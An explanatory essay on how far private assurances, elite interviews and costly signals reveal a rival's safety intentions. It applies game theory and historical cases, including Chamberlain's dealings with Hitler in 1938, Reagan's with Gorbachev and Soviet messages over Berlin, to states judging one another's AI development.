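# How much private assurances and elite interviews reveal about a rival's safety intentions

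## When a statement is evidence of intentions

Governments and companies that handle dangerous technology try to judge how carefully their rivals will handle it. Part of the evidence is physical, such as satellite photographs, inspections and accident records. Much of the rest consists of statements, such as a president's promise over dinner, a ministry's published pledge, a chief executive's account to investors of how the firm will manage a risky product, or a scientist's explanation to a visiting colleague of what people in the capital really think. Research on whether such statements predict conduct comes mostly from international relations, the branch of political science that studies how states deal with one another, and from game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose.

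A government can err by believing a false promise or by dismissing a true one. Britain believed Hitler's promises in 1938 and was unprepared when he broke them. Dismissing a true promise is also dangerous, because misplaced distrust can bring states with compatible goals into conflict, a problem scholars call the security dilemma, as Yoder (2026) describes in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, see the same danger in artificial intelligence. If foreign governments come to regard American AI development as a threat to their survival, they may take extreme preventive action, whatever Washington intends to do with the technology.

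A rival's safety intentions are its plans about whether to limit a dangerous activity, test it before going further, disclose what goes wrong, or halt. Plans differ from motives, a distinction Yarhi-Milo draws in *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2013), a study of how leaders and intelligence services judge adversaries. A laboratory may plan to keep a moratorium because its scientists fear an accident, or because a large foreign customer insists on one. The plan is the same in both cases, but a laboratory with the second motive may drop it once the customer leaves.

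### Four kinds of statement

A *private assurance* is a statement about one's own intentions or conduct, made out of public view to a rival, partner or investor. Some are sent through a back channel, a secret route for messages between leaders that bypasses normal diplomatic channels. The public often learns of an assurance only from a readout, one side's official summary of a private meeting. The other side's readout may omit it.

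An *official declaration* is a public statement of intentions by a government or company, such as a speech, a treaty declaration or a published commitment.

*Track II dialogue* is policy talks between unofficial experts from rival states. *Track 1.5 talks* also include some officials acting unofficially. An *elite interview* is a research interview with someone chosen for their position or inside knowledge, and it is often not for attribution.

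Private assurances and official declarations come from people who claim to speak for the state or company. Experts at a Track II meeting and interviewees mostly describe decisions that other people will make. A physicist who tells a foreign colleague "our leaders take this seriously" is describing the leaders' attitude without promising anything. The physicist can be honest and well informed and still be mistaken about what the leaders will do.

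### How far a statement should move belief

An assurance is evidence that a rival is safe to the extent that a safe rival would be more likely to give it than an unsafe one. A safe rival usually would give it, but that usually settles very little, because an unsafe rival might well give it too. The *likelihood ratio* is how much more probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. To update a belief, an observer multiplies the prior odds by this ratio.

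Suppose an observer thinks a rival is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. Safe rivals give a reassuring statement 95% of the time, and unsafe ones give it 80% of the time, since they also want to be left alone. Hearing the statement multiplies the odds that the rival is safe by 95/80, or about 1.19, which raises the observer's estimate from 50% to about 54%. If safe rivals pass a certain inspection 90% of the time and unsafe ones 20% of the time, a pass would raise the estimate from 50% to about 82%.

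| What the observer learns | Probability if safe | Probability if unsafe | Likelihood ratio | Belief that the rival is safe, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The rival gives the assurance | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 54% |
| The rival refuses to give it | 5% | 20% | 0.25 | 20% |
| The rival passes the inspection | 90% | 20% | 4.5 | 82% |
| The rival fails the inspection | 10% | 80% | 0.125 | 11% |

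The figures are invented, but the asymmetry in the top two rows is typical of routine statements. When nearly everyone makes a statement, its absence is much stronger evidence than its presence. An observer learns almost nothing from a meeting in which the other side recites its usual commitments, but would have reason for alarm if it declined to recite them.

Repetition causes a different kind of error. Suppose a researcher interviews ten officials and all ten give the same reassurance. If they are all repeating one official line, the second to tenth interviews add nothing, because those officials would have said the same words whatever the truth was. The probability that the rival is safe stays at about 54%. If the answers were independent, the researcher could multiply ten ratios of 1.19 to get about 5.6, which implies an 85% probability and would make the ten conversations better evidence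 than a passed inspection. Real interviews fall somewhere between these two cases, so the researcher has to ask what else could have produced the agreement, such as a shared briefing, employer or newspaper.

### What cheap talk can convey

In this example, an unsafe rival gives the assurance 80% of the time, although it could give it every time without penalty. Game theorists use the term *cheap talk* for messages that carry no penalty for the sender and bind no one. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that how much such a message can convey depends on how far apart the interests of speaker and listener are, and that it is worthless only in the extreme case where they are too far apart.

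Their model has a sender who knows something and a receiver who has to act on it. In the simplest version, the truth is a number *t* between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Here *t* can stand for how safe a rival's programme is, from reckless at 0 to exemplary at 1. The receiver picks a level of trust, *a*, and wants it to match *t*, so its loss is the squared distance between the two. The sender wants a little more trust than the truth warrants, so its loss is the squared distance between *a* and *t* + *b*, where *b* is the sender's bias.

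Exact honesty cannot last in this setting. If the receiver took every report at face value, the sender would add *b* to each one, and the receiver would soon stop trusting the exact figures. The sender can still be honest about which of several ranges the truth lies in, and the receiver responds with the middle of that range.

For such an arrangement to hold, a sender whose true value sits exactly on the border between two ranges must like both messages equally. Otherwise senders near the border would switch to the message they preferred. Wolitzky (2024), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reduces this condition to a rule for the borders: each one equals twice the previous border, minus the one before that, plus 4*b*. In other words, every range is wider than the one below it by 4*b*. If the lowest range has width *w*, then *N* ranges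 fill the scale from 0 to 1 when

*Nw* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

Since *w* must be positive, *N* ranges are possible only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* is less than 1. The largest *N* that satisfies this is the maximum number of distinct messages the sender can convey.

With a bias of 1/20, the expression equals 0.6 for three ranges, which passes, and 1.2 for four, which fails. The sender can therefore use at most three distinct messages, with cut-offs near 0.13 and 0.47. These three messages remove about four-fifths of the receiver's uncertainty, measured as variance. At a bias of 1/5, only two messages remain, one for the worst tenth of the scale and one for everything else. At 1/4 or more, the messages convey no information. Below 1/4, these figures are upper limits, because there is always another equilibrium in which the receiver ignores the sender and the sender, knowing this, sends uninformative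 messages.

With a bias of 1/20, the most flattering message covers more than half the scale, from 0.47 to 1, while the least flattering one covers only the bottom 13%. Even an honest claim to be very safe is therefore vague compared with an admission of trouble. The bias depends on the subject. Two laboratories that fear the same accident may have almost identical interests when they discuss how to prevent it, but they have sharply opposed interests when one asks whether the other is secretly exceeding a limit that binds them both.

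Wolitzky notes that if the sender wants the receiver to choose "accept" over "reject" whatever the truth, then no message sent without effort or risk can be informative. Many assurances about secret programmes fit this case, because a government wants inspectors to go home whether or not it has a hidden weapons plant.

Two results in the same lecture show that statements can be informative even here. In the first, a seller with two goods, who only wants to make a sale, cannot credibly say that both are excellent but can credibly say which is better, since the seller earns the same either way. In the lecture's example, this raises the buyer's expected value for the recommended good from 1/2 to 2/3. By the same reasoning, an expert who ranks dangers ("people here worry more about theft than about accidents") may be more informative than one who declares the whole programme sound. The result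 is fragile, because a seller who even slightly prefers to sell one of the goods might recommend it regardless. In the second result, there are two senders, and the receiver can respond to any disagreement in a way that hurts them both, so each has a reason to tell the truth as long as the other does. This is an argument for separate interviews, but it fails when the interviewees have agreed on their answers in advance.

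Hostile statements can be better evidence of a state's intentions than friendly ones. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, modelled crises in which a threatened state can do more than stand firm or back down: it can look for allies, build arms or strike first. In the model, an adversary's costless diplomatic statements can change what other states believe about its intentions. Because hostile statements invite these responses, a state has reason to avoid making ones it does not mean, but no similar reason to avoid insincere reassurances.

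### Costly signals and indices

If a rival with opposed interests reveals little through statements it loses nothing by making, the alternative is to look for *costly signals*. These are statements or acts from which a party with bad intentions would lose more than a party with good ones. Yoder's condition is that the signal must impose a loss on a hypothetical dishonest sender, but it need not impose any on an honest one.

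Most of the theory grew out of the study of threats, and assurances have received less attention, but the economist Thomas Schelling saw early that threats depend on them. A gunman who says "one more step and I shoot" will be obeyed only if the victim also believes that stopping will help. For *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro surveyed a representative sample of Americans about an imaginary confrontation with China, varying China's power and past behavior. Greater power made China's threats more believable and its promises of restraint less so. A past record of restraint made the promises more believable. Because the respondents were ordinary citizens rather than officials with access to intelligence, the experiment supports the logic better than it measures the size of the effect in a real crisis.

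Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two ways for leaders to make a message costly. They can *tie their hands*, for instance by making a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking, or *sink costs* by paying for something at the outset, such as mobilising troops. Tying hands in this sense requires an audience, which is one reason to distinguish official declarations from private assurances. A private assurance has no audience unless the recipient can publish it. It may still be franker and more detailed, since the speaker does not have to defend it at home.

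*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) expands Fearon's two kinds of costly signal to four, based on when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later. A government that dismantles a plant bears the cost now, whatever it does later. One that agrees to fund resident inspectors for twenty years pays in instalments, also whatever it does later. A public pledge carries a cost only if the government later breaks it. With the fourth kind, which Quek calls a reducible cost, the sender pays now but recovers the money by keeping its word, as when a state converts a weapons factory into a vaccine plant that turns a profit only if it keeps making vaccines. In Quek's experiments, costs of the first three kinds made a message more credible than a costless one only when they were high. Reducible costs helped even when they were low. If this carries over to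 governments, most token gestures do not make an assurance more credible.

Costly signals of good intentions also have a weakness that costly threats mostly lack. Yoder points out that the most prominent ways to reassure a rival tend to make the sender more vulnerable, so honest states hesitate to use them. Opening a site to foreign inspectors, for example, exposes its secrets along with its safety record. Suppose that only 40% of safe rivals therefore accept an intrusive inspection, against 10% of unsafe ones. Acceptance is then strong evidence and raises an even prior that the rival is safe to 80%. Refusal lowers it only to 40%, because most safe rivals refuse too, so an observer who treats every refusal as proof of bad intentions will misjudge many honest states.

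The political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished *signals*, which an actor sends to create an impression, from *indices*, which the observer believes the actor cannot easily fake. The profile *Robert Jervis Illuminating the Dilemmas of International Politics* describes indices as evidence that would require too great a sacrifice to fake, or that is too integral to the actor's make-up. In an elite interview, the prepared answer is a signal. If a ministry's senior expert turns out never to have heard of the testing rule the ministry announced last year, that ignorance is closer to an index and more useful than the prepared answer.

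Under that definition, whether something counts as an index depends on what the observer believes. Yarhi-Milo gives the example of social unrest inside a rival state. An official who thinks that leaders start foreign wars to distract an angry public will read unrest as an index of aggression, while a colleague who rejects that theory will not. Yarhi-Milo also argues that policymakers sometimes pass over costly signals and rely on vivid, personal information, such as their impression of a leader they have met, even though the leader may give up nothing to make a good impression.

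### Reputation for honesty

Even without inspectors or troops, a bluff can hurt the state that makes it if the same parties expect to deal with each other again. Sartori makes this argument in *The Might of the Pen* (2003), which models diplomacy as cheap talk in an endlessly repeated game. A state that others catch bluffing finds it harder to communicate afterwards and is less likely to get what it wants in the near future. States therefore have a reason to save their credibility for when they need it, which makes their statements informative.

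A lie is worth telling if the gain exceeds the chance of discovery times the value of future credibility. Any of these terms can make lying worthwhile. If a secret programme is likely to stay hidden for twenty years, the chance of discovery within the speaker's career is small. If the programme promises a decisive advantage, the gain is large. And future credibility is valuable only if the rival's opinion will still matter. Patell and Guest argue that a state that expected to gain overwhelming power from AI could feign restraint, wait, and then break its word, since the reputational damage might look trivial compared with the gain. They add that in practice rivals are uncertain whether such power is possible and whether any one country will get it, and that this makes reassurance more feasible than the worst case suggests.

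### How an assurance can fail

An assurance can fail to predict conduct in four ways: the speaker lies, does not know what their side intends, is later overruled or changes course, or means something different from what the listener understands. Nearly all of the theory above deals with lying, but a listener who could spot every lie could still be misled in the other three ways.

Even a senior speaker may not know the facts about their own side. Davis (2021), in the draft *War as an Internal Information Problem*, models a leader who depends on an intelligence agency for facts about the leader's own country. The agency is keener on war than the leader is. It reports truthfully when the country is weak, because it does not want to lose a war either, but it says the country is strong when its strength is only middling. The leader then offers the other side too little, and war follows although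 neither leader has lied to the other. The model is about military strength, but the mechanism is not specific to that subject. A programme director who wants funding to continue has the same reason to tell a minister that the accident record is fine, and the minister may sincerely repeat this to a foreign counterpart.

Policy changes are hardest to guard against when a promise is meant to last. Patell and Guest call this the type shift problem. In standard signalling models a state's character stays fixed, but in reality officials leave and those who remain change their minds. Suppose an inspection leaves an observer 82% confident in a rival's current leaders, and the rival has a one in ten chance each year of permanently abandoning its policy. After five years the observer should be only about 48% confident that the policy is still in force. By then the quality of the original evidence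 hardly matters. Libya may be an example. Cebul and colleagues recount that Muammar al-Gadhafi sought and received American assurances against regime change before he dismantled his nuclear programme in 2003. In 2011 the United States intervened militarily against his regime, which they write arguably broke those assurances. Different people were in office by then, and the assurances may have been sincere when Washington gave them.

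Where companies do the dangerous work, they can in effect overrule an official's assurance. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) notes that private firms lead much of the innovation in AI and that their incentives may diverge from those of the state where they are based. A minister's promise about a country's AI systems may therefore cover conduct that the minister does not control.

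Misunderstood words are the least studied of the four failures, partly because both sides in formal models know what each message means. Real phrases are less precise, so a company that promises not to "deploy" an untested system may still feel free to use it internally. One government may take "safe" to mean that a system stays under its operators' control, while another takes it to mean that the system does not threaten public order. Yoder describes a related ambiguity in cooperative acts, where the receiver may not know which issue the sender had in mind and so cannot tell whether the cooperation extends to the issue the receiver cares about most.

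A promise that a government breaks five years later may have been a lie, a mistake or a sincere plan that a successor dropped, and only internal records can show which. Kept promises are also ambiguous, since a state may behave well because others constrain it and stop when it grows stronger. So *revealed intention*, meaning what a party's later conduct or internal records show it meant to do, is often hard to establish even with hindsight. Yarhi-Milo reviewed more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports on three historical cases but did not assess whether the observers had been right, because that would first have required establishing what the Nazi and Soviet leaders believed their own intentions were.

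Sometimes a state has not formed an intention that its officials could reveal. Yarhi-Milo sorts adversaries into expansionist, status quo and opportunistic states. Opportunistic states do not actively seek change but may take it if they would lose little by doing so. Their officials can truthfully say that they have no plan to exceed a limit or skip a test. But nobody in the government may have decided what to do if a competitor were about to overtake them, in which case even the most candid official could not tell an interviewer.

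## Judging a leader in person: Hitler in 1938 and Gorbachev in 1985–1988

When one or two people decide a rival's policy, a foreign leader may try to judge them in person. Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister, flew to Germany three times in September 1938, partly to find out what Adolf Hitler intended. Ronald Reagan held four summits with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev between 1985 and 1988. Chamberlain and Reagan each decided that they could trust the other leader. Chamberlain was wrong, while Reagan was right that Soviet foreign policy was changing.

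### Hitler's promise to stop at the Sudetenland

Hitler was demanding the Sudetenland, the borderland of Czechoslovakia where about three million ethnic Germans lived. Most of the country's defences were there too, so once Germany held it, it could easily take the rest. Britain needed to know whether Hitler would stop at the Sudetenland. Chamberlain first met him at Berchtesgaden on 15 September. According to Chamberlain's own record of the talk, which The National Archives' *Chamberlain and Hitler, 1938* (2008) reproduces, he told Hitler that many people suspected him of wanting to dismember Czechoslovakia, and asked whether the Sudetenland was all he wanted. Hitler replied with a long speech about racial unity and said that he did not want a lot of Czechs.

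Hitler repeated this assurance privately at Godesberg a week later and publicly in Berlin on 26 September, when he called the Sudetenland his last territorial claim in Europe. The next day he sent Chamberlain a letter that included a promise to join a guarantee of what remained of Czechoslovakia once its other minorities were content. Chamberlain told the House of Commons, "I believe he means what he says" (collected speeches, republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2020). At Munich on 30 September, Germany, Britain, France and Italy agreed on the transfer of the Sudetenland, and Hitler and Chamberlain signed a declaration that they would handle further questions by consultation.

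Chamberlain wrote the same to his sister, which suggests that he was not saying such things in public merely to sell an agreement. In a letter of 19 September, which Yarhi-Milo quotes, he said that he had seen hardness and ruthlessness in Hitler's face but still had the impression of "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word".

Hitler had already decided otherwise. According to History Today's *The Munich Conference*, he had told army commanders that May that he would soon "smash Czechoslovakia by military action". His threats to Chamberlain were closer to what he told others than his reassurance was. At Berchtesgaden he said he would risk a world war rather than let the dispute drag on. Five days later, according to *Die Verhandlungen Hitlers mit Chamberlain*, he told two Hungarian ministers that he would settle the Czech question even at the risk of a world war, though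 he expected Britain and France to stay out. An observer who believed the threat and doubted the reassurance would have understood him fairly well, which fits Trager's argument that hostile statements can be better evidence than friendly ones.

### Evidence that Chamberlain set aside

By 1938 Hitler had a record that included reintroducing conscription in 1935, sending troops into the Rhineland in 1936 and annexing Austria in March 1938. *What's the context? 30 September 1938* (2013), a post on the British government's history blog, describes a five-year standoff in which Hitler repeatedly made and broke promises. Sir Robert Vansittart, the top official at the Foreign Office, had concluded by mid-1934 that Hitler was determined to overturn the order in Eastern Europe. Much of Vansittart's evidence was also talk, including Hitler's own writings and daily German speeches, broadcasts and teaching.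 But most of that talk was addressed to Germans, and Hitler was not using it to reassure foreign governments.

Other politicians doubted Hitler's assurance in September 1938. According to the UK Cabinet's *Conclusions of a Meeting of the Cabinet* (1938), the French prime minister, Édouard Daladier, and some British ministers feared that Hitler really aimed to dominate Central and South-Eastern Europe. Daladier argued that, if so, the assurance was not enough and Britain should guarantee what remained of Czechoslovakia. Britain agreed, although its secretary for war, Leslie Hore-Belisha, warned that it could not carry out the promise. When German troops marched in six months later, Chamberlain told the Commons that Britain no longer considered itself bound, because Slovakia's declaration of independence had ended the state Britain had proposed to guarantee.

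Hitler gave Chamberlain two chances to test his honesty. At Berchtesgaden he said that 300 Sudeten Germans had died in the unrest, but The National Archives says this was untrue. Chamberlain later read the Commons the official Czechoslovak figures of 21 killed and 75 wounded, most of them Czechs. Hitler had also said that if Britain accepted self-determination for the Sudeten Germans, he would discuss how to carry it out. Chamberlain secured that acceptance from his own cabinet, France and Prague. At Godesberg, Hitler rejected the resulting plan and demanded that German troops occupy the territory by 1 October. Chamberlain told the Commons that this was a profound shock, but he did not think "for one moment" that Hitler had deliberately deceived him.

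Chamberlain had some reason to trust Hitler, who had promised to hold back his troops while the talks continued and did so. Chamberlain concluded that his visit alone had prevented an invasion. But Hitler had to keep the promise for only about two weeks, and his own deadline was 1 October, so he gave up little by keeping it.

Chamberlain also had a reason to postpone war whether or not he trusted Hitler. General Ismay, secretary of the committee that planned Britain's defence, advised on 20 September that if war had to come, it would be better to fight in six to twelve months, because Britain could use the time to improve its air defences. Chamberlain later said he had sped up rearmament after Munich because he would not relax precautions until his policy of appeasement was established and others had accepted it. The Munich agreement may therefore have been defensible even if he was wrong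 to trust Hitler.

That reading still affected how Chamberlain treated new evidence. Over the winter, intelligence reports that Hitler was thinking of attacking in the West alarmed most of the cabinet, including the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax. Chamberlain preferred the reports of Nevile Henderson, his ambassador in Berlin, who also relied on personal contact. On 9 March 1939, six days before German troops entered Prague, Henderson wrote that Hitler, as an individual, was as likely to keep his word as any other foreign statesman.

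In 1937 Henderson wrote that he was disinclined to believe Germany had aggressive intentions against Britain unless it went back on the naval agreement the two countries had signed in 1935. Hitler renounced that agreement in April 1939, so the warning sign Henderson had chosen appeared a month after Germany occupied Prague. In his memoir (republished by Distributed Proofreaders Canada, 2019), Henderson wrote that for two years he had hoped for "a word of truth in some at least" of Hitler's assurances.

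### After Prague

Hitler's earlier moves had brought ethnic Germans under his rule or put troops on German soil, which even a statesman with limited aims might have done. Now he was taking over the Czechs he had said he did not want. Chamberlain was cautious on the first day and declined to accuse anyone of bad faith. Two days later, in Birmingham, he went through Hitler's assurances one by one and asked how far anyone could rely on any others Hitler gave. The next day he told the cabinet that no one could rely on them at all, and by the end of the month Britain had promised to defend Poland. Hitler's assurance about the Czechs had been false, but it was specific enough that breaking it changed minds. If he had promised only to respect the peace of Europe, he could have explained his actions more easily.

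Chamberlain broke a promise of his own that spring. On 29 March 1939 he told Parliament that Britain would rely on voluntary recruitment, and on 26 April his government announced conscription. He said the earlier answer had "truly represented the intentions of the Government at that time" and that he had since changed his mind, partly because Britain had taken on new obligations to Poland, Greece and Romania. If he was telling the truth, a foreign visitor who judged him sincere on 29 March would have been right, but would still have been wrong to expect the policy to last even a month.

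### Gorbachev and Reagan

Reagan had called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" in 1983 and believed that it sought world domination. After Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, the two men met in Geneva that November, in Reykjavik in October 1986, in Washington in December 1987 and in Moscow in May 1988, and they had long private conversations at these summits. Reagan later wrote of a chemistry between them that came very close to friendship, and he repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev as a reason to think that Soviet aims had changed. His secretary of state, George Shultz, came to trust the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, in much the same way.

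Yet the first two summits did not change Reagan's view of Soviet aims. A month after Geneva he still thought Gorbachev was pursuing traditional Soviet goals, and in 1986 he said he had "no illusions about the Soviets or their ultimate intentions". Yarhi-Milo judges that Gorbachev's proposals in 1985 and 1986, when he also paused Soviet nuclear testing, involved too little sacrifice to count as strong signals. Gorbachev made larger sacrifices later, and Reagan's opinion changed while he was making them.

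| Period | What the Soviet side did | Reagan and Shultz | US intelligence estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985–1986 | Made arms control proposals; met Reagan at Geneva and Reykjavik | Reagan still saw Soviet aims as expansionist | Gorbachev wanted to ease American pressure and protect Soviet power |
| 1987 | Accepted unequal missile cuts; privately promised to leave Afghanistan; signed the missile treaty in December | Both began to revise their views | His moves were tactical and Soviet goals had not changed |
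| First half of 1988 | Announced and began the withdrawal from Afghanistan; proposed competitive elections and other political reforms | Both became convinced that Soviet intentions had changed | No revision |
| December 1988 | Announced large one-sided troop cuts in Eastern Europe | Already convinced | No revision until mid-1989 |

The 1987 INF Treaty abolished both sides' ground-based intermediate-range missiles and required the Soviet Union to destroy far more of them than the United States. Reagan's belief thus changed after Gorbachev had accepted the missile cuts and begun to leave Afghanistan, but before Gorbachev announced the troop cuts, his last and largest military concession. By the Moscow summit, Reagan was saying that his "evil empire" remark belonged to another era. He did not need the troop cuts to trust Gorbachev, but conversation alone had not persuaded him either.

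Some of what persuaded him was more than talk but less than a major concession. He had given Gorbachev lists of people who wanted to leave the Soviet Union, and by late 1987 some of them were receiving exit permits, although neither leader had discussed the matter in public. The permits were a small concession compared with a missile treaty, but they showed that a private request to Gorbachev could produce results.

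Shevardnadze's promise about Afghanistan is the clearest example of a private assurance that predicted what a rival would do. In September 1987 he told Shultz that Soviet troops would leave within a year. Shultz believed him, and Gorbachev confirmed the decision publicly the following February. The last troops left in February 1989, about five months later than Shevardnadze had said. The CIA had not foreseen the withdrawal.

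American intelligence agencies misjudged Gorbachev for longer than the president did. Their joint assessments, called National Intelligence Estimates, described his diplomacy as a way to relieve a failing economy and slow American weapons programmes while preserving Soviet strength. This may have been a fair account of his motives, since he did need to spend less on arms, but the agencies inferred from it that his plans were only tactical. They also overestimated Soviet strategic forces and military spending, which made the country look more hostile. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell in November 1989, they issued an estimate that still warned of a possible unprovoked Soviet attack on Western Europe.

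Caspar Weinberger, Reagan's secretary of defense until late 1987, was not persuaded either. In 1990 he wrote that neither the missile treaty nor the retreat from Afghanistan meant that Moscow had given up its long-term aggressive designs. He had met the Soviet leaders less often than Reagan and Shultz, which could explain the difference. But he had also started out more suspicious, and he thought Gorbachev's commitment to communism was the most important clue to his intentions. His case therefore cannot show how much the meetings contributed.

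### What leaders notice and what agencies count

Yarhi-Milo's *selective attention thesis* explains why leaders and intelligence agencies draw different conclusions about the same rival. It has two hypotheses, one about leaders and one about agencies.

The first, the *subjective credibility hypothesis*, holds that leaders choose which evidence to believe based on their existing expectations of the rival, their theories about what its behavior reveals, and how vivid the evidence is. Vivid evidence is concrete, emotionally engaging and close at hand. A face-to-face conversation is much more engaging than a table of missile numbers, though the numbers may be more reliable.

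Yarhi-Milo argues that some leaders do not revise their beliefs at all after a costly signal, while others revise them a great deal after a conversation that involved no such signal. This departs from updating by likelihood ratios, under which two people who start with the same belief should respond to the same evidence in the same way, and evidence against a belief should always weaken it at least slightly.

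The second, the *organizational expertise hypothesis*, is that intelligence agencies judge a rival's intentions by its weapons because they know the most about those. They put most of their effort into tracking weapons, which sit in known bases and are hard to hide. Governments also ask them what the rival intends, but they have no straightforward method for finding out. Inferring intentions from weapons can become circular. American analysts made assumptions about Soviet intentions to estimate future Soviet forces, and then used those estimates to infer Soviet intentions.

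Yarhi-Milo tested the thesis against two alternatives. According to the *capabilities thesis*, observers infer intentions from a rival's military strength and changes in it. According to the *behavior thesis*, they infer intentions from costly acts other than arming or disarming, such as joining or leaving binding institutions, sending troops abroad or bringing them home, and signing arms control treaties. An arms control treaty should therefore change observers' minds when the parties sign it if the behavior thesis is right, but only when the weapons start to disappear if the capabilities thesis is right.

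Yarhi-Milo searched some 30,000 documents for when leaders and agencies changed their assessments and what reasons they gave. The study covered President Jimmy Carter's government as well as Chamberlain's and Reagan's. Carter's advisers disagreed about the Soviet Union throughout his term. In 1978 the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, decided that Soviet intervention in Ethiopia was part of a larger design. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, saw it as opportunism, and Carter wavered. When the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, Carter adopted Brzezinski's view, but Vance still thought Moscow's main motive was defensive.

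Carter's reaction was partly personal. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and had told Congress that they now understood each other better "as leaders and as men". He took Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion, that the Afghan government had asked for troops, as an insult to his intelligence. Chamberlain also took Prague personally, because Hitler had given him his word. A personal meeting can make an assurance more believable, but it can also make a later breach more persuasive.

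Across the three cases, Yarhi-Milo found strong support for the selective attention thesis and moderate support for the behavior thesis. Acts such as the invasion of Afghanistan changed some minds, but leaders seldom agreed on which acts were informative. The capabilities thesis explained the agencies' judgements fairly well but explained the leaders' judgements badly. None of the Carter administration's three main decision-makers cited the Soviet military buildup to justify a judgement of Soviet intentions, although doing so would have helped Brzezinski's argument.

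The British evidence for the second hypothesis is thinner than the American. Political intelligence was the Foreign Office's job, so the military chiefs rarely discussed German intentions. All three cases concern Western democracies judging dictatorships, because the archives needed to study the reverse are mostly closed. Dictators may judge democratic leaders differently.

Estimates based on counting weapons were no more reliable than impressions formed in person. In 1938 the British chiefs of staff did not believe that Germany wanted the whole of Czechoslovakia, and that April they estimated that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. Britain's military attaché in Berlin made the most accurate forecast, reporting in November 1938 that Germany was likely to go to war in the autumn of 1939.

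### Can a meeting reveal sincerity?

Leaders' reliance on personal impressions does not show that the impressions are accurate. In an interview with Debenedetti (2016) in *Q&A*, Yarhi-Milo called this way of inferring intentions "highly biased" but noted that leaders see an opportunity in it.

To know how much weight an impression deserves, an observer would need to know how often leaders come to trust sincere counterparts and how often they come to trust insincere ones. Reagan trusted a sincere counterpart and Chamberlain an insincere one, which shows that both can happen but not how often. Someone who started with no idea how frequently such judgements are right, and then saw one success and one failure, could be 95% confident only that the rate lay between about 9% and 91%. Even that range overstates what the two cases show, because it treats them as random draws, when historians remember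 them because one ended in disaster and the other in triumph.

The political scientist Marcus Holmes defends personal diplomacy in *Face-to-Face Diplomacy* (2018). He argues that a meeting can convey information about intentions that a letter cannot, even when the other side has reason to lie, because people cannot fully control their faces and voices. He draws on neuroscience research suggesting that people understand others partly by simulating those people's actions and expressions in their own brains. In *The Personal Touch* (2012), Todd Hall and Yarhi-Milo make the more limited claim that leaders treat their impressions of a counterpart's sincerity as credible evidence and act on them.

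Holmes's argument offers a reason why meetings could be informative, but neuroscientists dispute how much such simulation contributes to reading intentions, and laboratory studies of lie detection give leaders little reason for confidence. Munich is also a difficult case for the theory. Chamberlain did notice ruthlessness in Hitler's face, so he may have seen the right cue and then ignored it. But the next leader will also leave a meeting with several impressions and no way of knowing which to trust.

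Chamberlain and Reagan held different beliefs before they met their counterparts, and observers at the time could have used that difference to weigh their impressions. Six months before his first flight, Chamberlain had already said that seizing all of Czechoslovakia would not fit Hitler's policy, so Hitler's assurances confirmed what he thought and hoped. Reagan's impressions of Gorbachev went against years of distrust. An insincere counterpart is less likely to charm a suspicious observer, so a suspicious observer's trust is stronger evidence of sincerity. But suspicious observers are also more likely to reject an honest counterpart, as Weinberger did.

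Chamberlain and Reagan also risked different things on their judgements. In October 1938 Czechoslovakia gave up its border defences, mostly in return for a promise about Hitler's future conduct. Reagan asked for particular acts, including the release of dissidents and withdrawal from Afghanistan. The missile treaty also let American inspectors watch the Soviet Union destroy the banned missiles, which would have been gone even if Gorbachev had turned out to be insincere.

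## Soviet private messages over Berlin and Cuba, 1958–1963

Leaders of hostile states seldom meet, so they send most of their private messages through ambassadors, letters and go-betweens. Soviet officials sent Washington many such messages about Berlin between 1958 and 1963. Some were threats, and two political scientists later measured how much these threats worried the White House. The messages about Cuba in 1962 were mostly assurances, and the most important one was false.

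West Berlin lay more than 100 miles inside East Germany, and its American, British and French garrisons depended on routes across communist territory. In November 1958 Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev publicly gave the three powers six months to withdraw, after which East Germany would control the routes. He dropped this ultimatum the next spring, then issued another when he met President John F. Kennedy in Vienna in June 1961. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall that August, and in October Soviet and American tanks faced each other 100 yards apart at a border crossing. Khrushchev let the second ultimatum lapse too.

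### Why public threats should be more believable

According to the standard theory, American officials should have learned more from Khrushchev's public threats than from his private ones. A leader who publicly backs down may lose support at home, and political scientists call this loss an *audience cost*. Fearon, in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (1994), modelled a crisis as a contest in which each leader can attack, back down or escalate at any moment, and the audience cost of backing down grows as the public confrontation continues. Leaders who are unwilling to fight therefore have a reason to back down early, so each time a leader stays in, the other side has more reason to think that leader will fight. A private threat should reveal much less, because a leader can drop it without the public knowing.

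Weeks (2008), in *Autocratic Audience Costs*, argues that nondemocratic leaders can incur audience costs too, so Khrushchev could have incurred them even though he faced no competitive elections. Much depends on whether political groups at home can and will act together to punish the leader, and whether they disapprove of backing down. Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964, although they had many complaints besides his retreats abroad.

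*Efficient Secrecy* (Kurizaki 2007) explains why governments make threats in private even though private threats are less believable. In the model, the government receiving the threat also has a domestic audience, so giving way is more humiliating when the threat is public. A private threat is therefore easier to obey, which can make up for its being less believable.

Suppose a government would lose 10 units by defying a real threat and 3 units by giving up whatever is in dispute. If it thinks a public threat is 80% likely to be real, defiance has an expected loss of 8. Yielding in public adds 4 units of humiliation, for a total loss of 7, so the government yields. If it thinks a private threat is only 50% likely to be real, defiance has an expected loss of 5, but yielding quietly loses only 3, so the government yields again. These invented figures show how a private threat can work as well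 as a public one while being less credible. Kurizaki therefore accepts that private statements convey less information.

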